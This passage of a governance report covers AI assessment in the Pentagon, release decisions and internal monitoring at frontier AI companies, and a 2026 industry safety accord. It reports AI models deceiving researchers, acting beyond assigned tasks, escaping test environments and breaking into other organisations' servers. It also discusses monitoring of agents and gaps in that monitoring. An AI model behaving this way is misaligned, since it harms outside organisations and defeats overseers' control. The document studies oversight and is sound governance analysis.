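A shorter test also reduces how much leadership support the team needs for a service to comply. Suppose a service could deploy a system 60 days sooner by skipping the assessment (g = 60). If leaders overrule it, it loses 120 days (L = 120), and the chance that the team notices is one half (p = 0.5). The expected loss from skipping is then 0.5 × q × 120 = 60q days, where q is the chance that leaders back the team, so the service complies only if it is certain that they will. If sharing results cuts the delay to 15 days, the service complies whenever q is at least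 0.25. The CDAO can influence how long a test takes, but may have little influence over how often the Secretary supports the team.

The saving depends on components accepting one another's work. A model that summarises Army maintenance records well might do badly with the Navy's, and a commander will have reason to doubt a test on someone else's data. The duty to match assessments to the risk of each use should help, since shared evidence could be enough for a low-risk office tool, while a targeting tool would need local tests. Assessors could also easily speed up assessments by checking very little, but the Pathway's argument depends on people trusting the results, so weak tests would eventually undermine it.

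### What civilian agencies have that the Pentagon lacks

Civilian agencies have chief AI officers too, and OMB requires the large ones to have an AI governance board chaired by the deputy secretary or someone of similar rank. A dispute between a chief AI officer and a powerful bureau can therefore go straight to someone senior to both. OMB also tells agencies to involve cross-functional teams with privacy experts when they buy AI, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Even so, compliance has not been prompt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that agencies had not met all the AI requirements in federal law and guidance, and Homeland Security was late with its safeguards. But civilian agencies are required to stop using high-impact AI that falls short. OMB's rules do not cover national security systems, which include much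 of what the Pentagon uses, and section 1533 has no such requirement.

### Does the design fit the evidence?

The team would score fairly well on paper against GAO's eight practices for cross-functional teams. Most of the doubts concern how the department will carry out the law:

| Practice | In the team's favour | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open and regular communication | Every service and command has a seat | No required schedule of meetings |
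| Well-defined goals | Named products with dates | The team must both assess AI and speed it up |
| Inclusive team environment | Components help write the standard | About 35 representatives, each with a boss at home |
| Well-defined structure | Section 911 provides for training and a shared workplace | The spectrum team waited months for offices, and training came years late |
| Autonomy | The Secretary may delegate decisions to the team | Nothing obliges the Secretary to do so |
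| Senior management support | The duty to set up the team falls on the Secretary | The Secretary's strategy puts speed first |
| Committed members | They know AI, computing and purchasing | Their home offices want AI in use quickly |
| Empowered leader | A direct line to the Secretary | The leader's everyday boss is an under secretary |

The first doubt is the easiest to resolve. Congress created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the same act to study where the technology is heading, and that committee must meet every quarter, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). A similar rule for the assessment team would have guarded against another gap like the council's.

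The team's prospects look worse under the compliance condition. The CDAO does not have a full list of the department's AI, so p is low for any system that nobody has reported. The law sets no penalty for ignoring the framework, so the Secretary determines L. q also depends on the Secretary, who has told the services to accept more risk. If L is zero, the team can't deter even a slightly beneficial shortcut, however good its standards are.

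The Secretary could change this without a new law. Government information systems already need a security approval before they operate, and the Secretary could make a completed AI assessment a condition of that approval. The services already know this process, and a missing assessment would stop a system by default, as a missing test record stops a submarine. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would make the approval process more uniform across the services, which would make such a rule easier to apply. The drawback is that slow assessments would hold up useful systems, so the team would need enough staff to keep pace.

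The services may also be more willing than the condition assumes. Nine of the ten components in GAO's survey were setting up oversight bodies while the central council was not meeting. Many will probably use the team's framework without any threat if the team can offer them something they lack, such as testing tools that work on classified systems or information that a single service could not get from a supplier. Cooperation is likely to be weakest when a commander wants a new system during a conflict. Such a system may have too few users to count as major, in which case the law does not require anyone to assess it.

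## Who inside an AI company can hold back a model?

The Pentagon's AI team depends on a Secretary who wants AI in use quickly. Safety staff at an AI company have a similar problem with their chief executive, and the models they may want to hold back are the company's main product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have each published a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks and related documents also show, in varying detail, who must approve a release.

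### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI ability that could lead to "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

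Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model. The decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to estimate the most that a determined user could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can first ask for a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study.
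3. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could happen, the protections against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision.
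6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Leadership appoints its members and its chair, and members serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework explicitly denies the group any power to "filibuster". The framework describes no way for the group to appeal to the board if Leadership overrules it. But any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive details, and may report a suspected breach. Leadership would therefore find it hard to overrule the group without anyone else at the company knowing.

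The board's committee is entitled to "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, so what it learns depends partly on what it asks. It has become more independent of the chief executive, Sam Altman. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced in September 2024 that Altman was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. The article also notes that the framework doesn't name the advisory group's members. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the framework how many of them also run products.

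### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, went further by committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust can choose a majority of the board, and its members have no financial stake in Anthropic.

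Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. In April, Anthropic had given the trust the right to request such reviews, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings.

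The change makes it easier for outsiders to find problems, which raises p in the compliance condition, but it removes a commitment about what happens after they find them. Anthropic still picks the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. This is better than letting a Gujarat plant hire its own auditor, but worse than assigning auditors at random.

Before general release of a model, Google DeepMind staff write a *safety case*, an argument that they have reduced the model's severe risks to an acceptable level, and an "appropriate corporate governance body" must review and approve it (Google DeepMind, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a later version of the policy extended these reviews to some large rollouts inside the company. Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases.

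Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a section on governance in April. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the new version, argues that the section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the tests | Its own staff, plus outsiders if it decides a release warrants them | Its own staff | Its own staff |
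| Who writes the recommendation | Staff write two reports, and the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation | Staff write the reports | Staff write a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | Before February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum |
| Does the decision-maker also answer for the product? | Yes | The chief executive does | The forum belongs to the laboratory that built the model |
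| Who can appeal | No set route for the advisory group; any employee can report a breach | The trust can request outside review of a Risk Report | No appeal in the steps published in 2025 |
| What the board sees | Whatever its safety committee requests; the board can reverse a decision | Before February 2026, the decision and the evidence, in advance | No board stage in the steps published in 2025 |

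### When the judge also sells the product

At OpenAI, the chief executive hears the safety group's case and is also responsible for the company's sales. This isn't unreasonable in itself. Similarly, the Navy official who certifies a submarine also wants it delivered. Somebody has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and the chief executive would be blamed for a disaster as well as for a delay.

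But the Navy's official can't rewrite the technical standard. At OpenAI, the advisory group only advises on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and Leadership decides. The same executive can therefore set the standard, judge whether a model meets it and accept any remaining risk. The board can overrule the executive on each of these decisions if it reviews them.

OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. There is a good argument for such clauses, since strict safeguards on one model prevent little if a rival offers the same ability without them. However,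 they also give a product executive a respectable reason to ask for weaker safeguards, and the safety staff would have to show that the rival's model is less capable or better protected than the executive thinks.

This arrangement was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber ability. The framework's guidance for a model with Critical cyber ability is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced on 18 August that it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released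 GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. The company's largest planned training run and many smaller jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI wrote that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays".

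A company that ignored its own framework would not have accepted these substantial burdens. But OpenAI was deciding what a Critical model required when it already had a model that probably qualified and that it wanted to release. The Navy, by contrast, wrote its submarine standards before the submarines that had to meet them came up for certification.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to launch an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Reuters attributed the decision to alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model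 had fallen short of the company's standards.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it.

This is the clearest public case of a safety finding stopping a launch at a leading AI company. Four things make it weaker evidence about the next dispute:

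- The flaw also harmed the product. OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, and customers would not want such a model to deceive them or do things they had not authorised. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the goals of the safety staff and the product staff were close. They would be further apart over a model that pleases its customers but could help a few of them make a weapon.
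- OpenAI already had a strong model on sale. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it was giving up an improvement and not its main product.
- The delay was fairly short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.
- OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. In July it had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A second incident so soon afterwards would have been very costly.

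In the compliance condition, g was lower than usual and L was higher, so q need not have been especially high to explain the decision. Even so, the safety staff or their superiors prevailed with only weeks left before the planned launch. One scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study was told that the launch date would stand whatever the testing found.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, acknowledges that stricter safety requirements are slowing the company's releases. OpenAI has some interest in appearing careful, but the cancelled launch and the paused training support the claim.

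### Holding back a model before its release

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test environment, so a review at release would have come too late. Each framework covers some risks that arise before release. For example, OpenAI's applies to powerful AI agents that only its own staff use. But an overseer can stop a training run only if it knows what is happening inside it.

In October 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a review by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, so it had no chance of catching misconduct in them.

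OpenAI described a narrower gap, writing in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff used and on the most advanced training runs, but had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. By 18 August it had begun requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. It announced this about two months before METR's review appeared, and the Hugging Face incident had given it enough reason to act.

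The new rules also shift the burden of proof. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to stop, as a missing weld record is in the submarine programme. At NASA, by contrast, engineers who suspected damage to Columbia had to prove it. One weakness of the new rules is that the research team, which loses time when a run stops, helps decide whether the alarm was false.

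OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a similar rule for whole training runs. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. OpenAI posted the proposal on 28 September, the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The guidelines are early, and the company is still working on a framework to put them into practice. It accepts that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

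OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used when the monitored models run. A research team would avoid that extra computing if its work were classed as exempt, so it has a reason to argue that its model is slightly less capable than Sol. Any rule with a threshold creates this kind of incentive, as Homeland Security found with its high-impact label.

### Computing power and staff

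In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* that it was forming a safety team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised it 20 per cent of the computing power secured by then, over four years.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips and that it never received close to 20 per cent. Altman responded to Leike's departure by agreeing that the company had much more to do, and said it was committed to doing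 it.

The people Fortune spoke to may have seen only part of the company's plans, and several of them probably sympathised with the team. But the promise was hard to enforce because it set no amount for any single year, so OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year without technically breaking its word. The team also had to request its chips from leaders who were deciding at the same time how many chips the products would get. The Pentagon's spectrum team had much the same problem with its budget.

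The monitoring requirement avoids this by tying the computing power for monitoring to each training run, so the safety staff don't have to ask for it separately. This works for routine checks but not for open-ended research, which isn't tied to a particular run.

There is also a dispute about who now assesses catastrophic risks at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams took over, with different people handling biological and cyber risks, and apparently nobody lost a job. The article described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

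OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that it had strong research leaders for cyber risk, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ over whether these people are still a team. If OpenAI's account is right, they report to the head of safety, and Katz and Allen's research suggests that this matters more than the label. Specialists who sit with engineers may also get better information about the models. However, OpenAI might lose a group whose members compare risks across subjects. The Safety Advisory Group could still make those comparisons, but its members are company leaders who may have little time to do so.

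### Three dismissals

By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

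The researchers had posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

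The public evidence doesn't settle this. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers know what they sent but may not know everything the company considered. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work that the company asked for. Companies have good reasons for such rules. For example, a detailed description of how AI agents broke into another company's servers could help someone repeat the attack.

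Whatever the reason for them, dismissals like these can affect what other staff report. In the audit example, p was d × r, the chance of finding a shortfall multiplied by the chance of reporting it. Suppose OpenAI's researchers would find 80 per cent of serious problems and used to report 90 per cent of those to an outside reviewer, so that p was 0.72. If uncertainty about the rules cuts the share they report to 50 per cent, p falls to 0.4, even though they are just as good at finding problems. The researchers raised this concern in their letter, warning that the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement.

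A company can limit the damage by writing down in advance what its staff may tell an outside evaluator, and by naming someone who can quickly approve anything else. The law gives the Pentagon's weapons-testing Director access to the records, so the Director doesn't depend on an employee's judgement about what to share. METR had no such right at OpenAI, so its access depended on the company's agreement.

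### Doubts among the staff

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

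OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's first point matters for anyone designing a gate, because a company could obey a strict release rule by never releasing a model while its own engineers used that model every day to write code and run experiments. If a model is hard to control, its developer's network may be one of the more dangerous places to use it. The company would give up sales of the model but keep much of its benefit, so the decision to keep using it would face less commercial scrutiny than a launch does. There would also be no outside customers to report problems.

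The Axios report shows that the doubts exist but not how widespread they are. "Many employees" could be a tenth of the safety staff or most of the company. Their existence also doesn't show that leaders are ignoring them, since the models were still unreleased. Both replies described what the companies might do, without committing them to hold back any particular model.

### Why the public cases can't give a rate

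Counting these cases would not give a reliable estimate of how often safety staff prevail, because disputes become public only if a company announces them or somebody leaks them. Most disputes probably end in a meeting, with a launch moved by a week or a safeguard added, and nobody outside the company hears about them.

The bias could go in either direction. Staff who lose an argument may have more reason to talk to a journalist than those who win, which would make companies look worse than they are. On the other hand, a company may announce its own restraint and keep quiet about the warnings it overruled. Two invented companies show how much this matters:

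| | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Safety staff prevail | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that such a case becomes public | 2.5% | 10% |
| Product staff prevail | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that such a case becomes public | 10% | 2.5% |
| Public cases in which safety staff prevailed | 2 | 2 |
| Public cases in which product staff prevailed | 2 | 2 |

Company A backs its safety staff four times as often as Company B, but a newspaper reader would see the same four stories about each. This is because Company A's safety staff talk freely when they are overruled, while Company B publicises its cancelled launches and its staff are afraid to speak.

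Even the full list of disputes would not fully show how strong a company's oversight is. A company might have few disputes because its product teams expect the safety staff to prevail and fix models before anyone has to object, or because its safety staff always lose and have stopped objecting.

OpenAI could work out part of the rate by counting how often Leadership rejected the advisory group's recommendations, because its framework requires it to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Without such a count, a fall in leaks from a company is hard to interpret. Leaders may have begun to side with the safety staff, or the staff may have seen colleagues dismissed and decided to say less.

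## What will the internal checks that AI companies promised in 2026 add?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had their own release procedures, but these differed a good deal; Google DeepMind's published steps, for example, did not include the board. The accord commits all six companies to the same checks.

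### Four layers

Apart from the signatures, the accord fills a single page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, in which each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What the company promises | Closest role in the three lines model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | To monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to keep models from hacking into systems | First line, perhaps with help from the second |
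| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that any problems are fixed | Second line or internal audit |
| External auditor or evaluator | To assess independently whether the controls work | None, since it comes from outside |
| Independent board committee | To hear from the people who run the controls and from the auditors, and to make sure that problems are fixed | The board |

The controls have to cover training as well as deployment, and recent incidents show why. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments.

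The internal team is the hardest layer to interpret. The passage on the board committee mentions "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is a form of internal audit. But the team must also ensure that problems are fixed, a management job that internal auditors are supposed to stay out of. A company could put the team in its safety department, in its audit department or directly under the board without breaking its promise.

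The accord also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a training run or a launch. Each company must "empower an internal team", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, but the accord doesn't list any powers for that team.

### The case for a voluntary promise

The accord came together quickly. Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He reportedly pitched it there and then drafted the text himself (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Congress would have taken far longer and might have written into law a test that the next generation of models made useless. The companies instead agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve.

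A joint promise also weakens one of the better excuses for taking a shortcut, that a rival will take it anyway. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks make some allowance for what competitors do. If all six companies run the same checks, each loses less ground by running them, so the gain from skipping them (g in the compliance condition) is smaller. This works only among the signatories, and only if each believes the others are keeping their word. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

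Supporters expect the checks to increase public trust too. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who has called for slower development, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

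### Objections to self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies "have to self-police". It creates no new legal requirements or penalties, so on paper a company loses nothing by breaking it (L is zero). In practice L is probably a little higher. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a company that ignored the accord would strengthen the argument for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive their customers, which might cover a public safety promise that a company never meant to keep.

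A more serious objection is that some companies may already have had enough warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, staff had found the danger and spoken up, so p was high and q was low. A second team and an outside auditor would have given the same executives more warnings to dismiss. Of the four layers, only the board committee could have overruled them.

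That committee has to be independent, but the accord doesn't define "independent". Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who becomes too troublesome. Anthropic's directors are better protected from the chief executive because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of them.

The accord doesn't define an independent auditor either. In Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), the head of a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity points out that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, while another might agree on a scope that left out the main risks and then show customers a favourable report. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, use defined criteria and submit to independent reviews of their own quality.

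Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from rules that require them. But the pollution trial in Gujarat supports her main point, because auditors there misreported readings when the plants chose and paid them. Under the accord, each AI company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, and nobody has promised to recheck the results.

### Deadlines, but no auditors yet

The government's task force for following up the accord is the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run its working group on the accord (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its leaders warned AI companies that "delayed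 notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". The first official meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what they would do if a company did either.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

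| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its internal team, take on an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Settle minimum standards for the controls and, if it can, convene the board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards to be audited. Auditors hired that early could help make the standards testable, but they would then be checking rules they had helped write. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The commitment to hold the board meeting is also weaker than the others, since the companies "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

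The wording of the team's job also changed. In September, the internal team was supposed to check whether the controls worked. In the December statement, the companies promised to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is what the controls themselves are for. A company could keep this version of the promise by pointing to its existing safety staff, and nobody would then be checking their work.

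By early December, none of the six companies seems to have announced an auditor, a head for its checking team or a charter for its board committee under the accord. They still had several weeks before the deadline, so this isn't evidence of bad faith. Some already have parts of the structure. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and the company let METR examine its monitoring before the accord set a deadline for auditors. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. For these two companies, the accord may change little on paper unless an auditor gets wider or more regular access than earlier reviewers had.

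The task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). This could help the companies agree on common standards, but it could also make it harder for officials to notice that one company is lagging behind the rest.

### What an internal audit department would do

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed much of this structure years before the accord. He wrote the 2022 article that brought the three lines model to AI developers, then *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). To resolve the ambiguity about the internal team, he would make it independent of senior management and have it report directly to the board.

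Schuett argues that advanced AI is hard to govern because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, a company may be unable to stop a released model from doing harm, models can spread quickly, and risk assessments are unreliable. He writes that AI developers did not seem to follow established risk governance practices, and that they should adopt those used in other industries before inventing new ones.

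He thinks internal audit could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The whistleblowing role looks more valuable since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. An engineer who is unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator could instead go to an internal auditor, who can see the confidential material and report to the board. This raises r, the chance in the audit example that a person who finds a problem reports it.

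The board could learn some of this from the external auditor. But an external auditor usually sees what the company shows it over a few weeks, while an internal auditor works there all year and can learn which records are unreliable. The external auditor has less reason to worry about a career inside the company. Schuett therefore suggests that companies coordinate the two.

He also considers three objections:

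- *Internal audit adds friction.* It does take up engineers' time, although an audit after the fact delays a launch much less than a gate does.
- *Senior managers can capture it.* A reporting line to the board helps, but Abbott and colleagues suspect that such lines are often ceremonial, and an auditor who hopes for a job in research has a reason to be lenient.
- *It is only as good as its people.* Research on listed companies supports this strongly, as competence was a better predictor of auditors' results than formal independence.

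The last objection seems the most serious for AI companies, because the training teams want to hire many of the same people who could tell whether a monitor on a training run is missing problems. Schuett concludes that internal audit may not be enough but that companies shouldn't skip such an obvious step.

### What the law already requires

Some of what the companies promised overlaps with California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out and cover catastrophic risks from models that the company uses only internally.

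SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people in the company who can deal with it. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients. Large developers must have a channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

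The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Its safety chapter asks each company to assign four responsibilities, which closely follow the three lines model:

| Responsibility | Who should have it |
| --- | --- |
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
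| Ownership of the risk | Executives and the managers who run the work |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who is not also responsible for research or product development |
| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, reporting to the board or another independent body |

This is far more specific than the accord, which does not bar a head of research from running the checks on research. Under the code, independent outside evaluators should also test models, unless a similar model has already proved safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show compliance some other way.

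The two laws differ most in L. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so such a fine would matter mainly as bad publicity. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine could exceed the gain from almost any single shortcut.

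SB 53 could still make the accord stronger, because it requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a company wrote the accord's four layers into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce what had been a moral promise. But the same requirement gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

### One exemption under two reporting lines

Suppose a company requires an automated monitor to watch every large training run. A training team plans a run that will take 30 days on the chips it has been given. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used, so the monitored run will take about 36 days and the team will miss its launch date by about six days. The team asks for an exemption, arguing that the run mostly repeats an earlier one in which the monitor found nothing, which may well be true.

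The shortcut saves six days (g = 6). If someone overrules the team after it has started without the monitor, the team has to return to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat the work, and it loses 20 days (L = 20). All the numbers here are invented.

Each of the accord's layers of checks could detect the gap. The monitoring system's log will have no entry for the run, and the checking team can compare that log with the record of which teams are using the chips. The external auditor might include the run in a sample, but probably months later. The board committee knows only what the other layers report to it.

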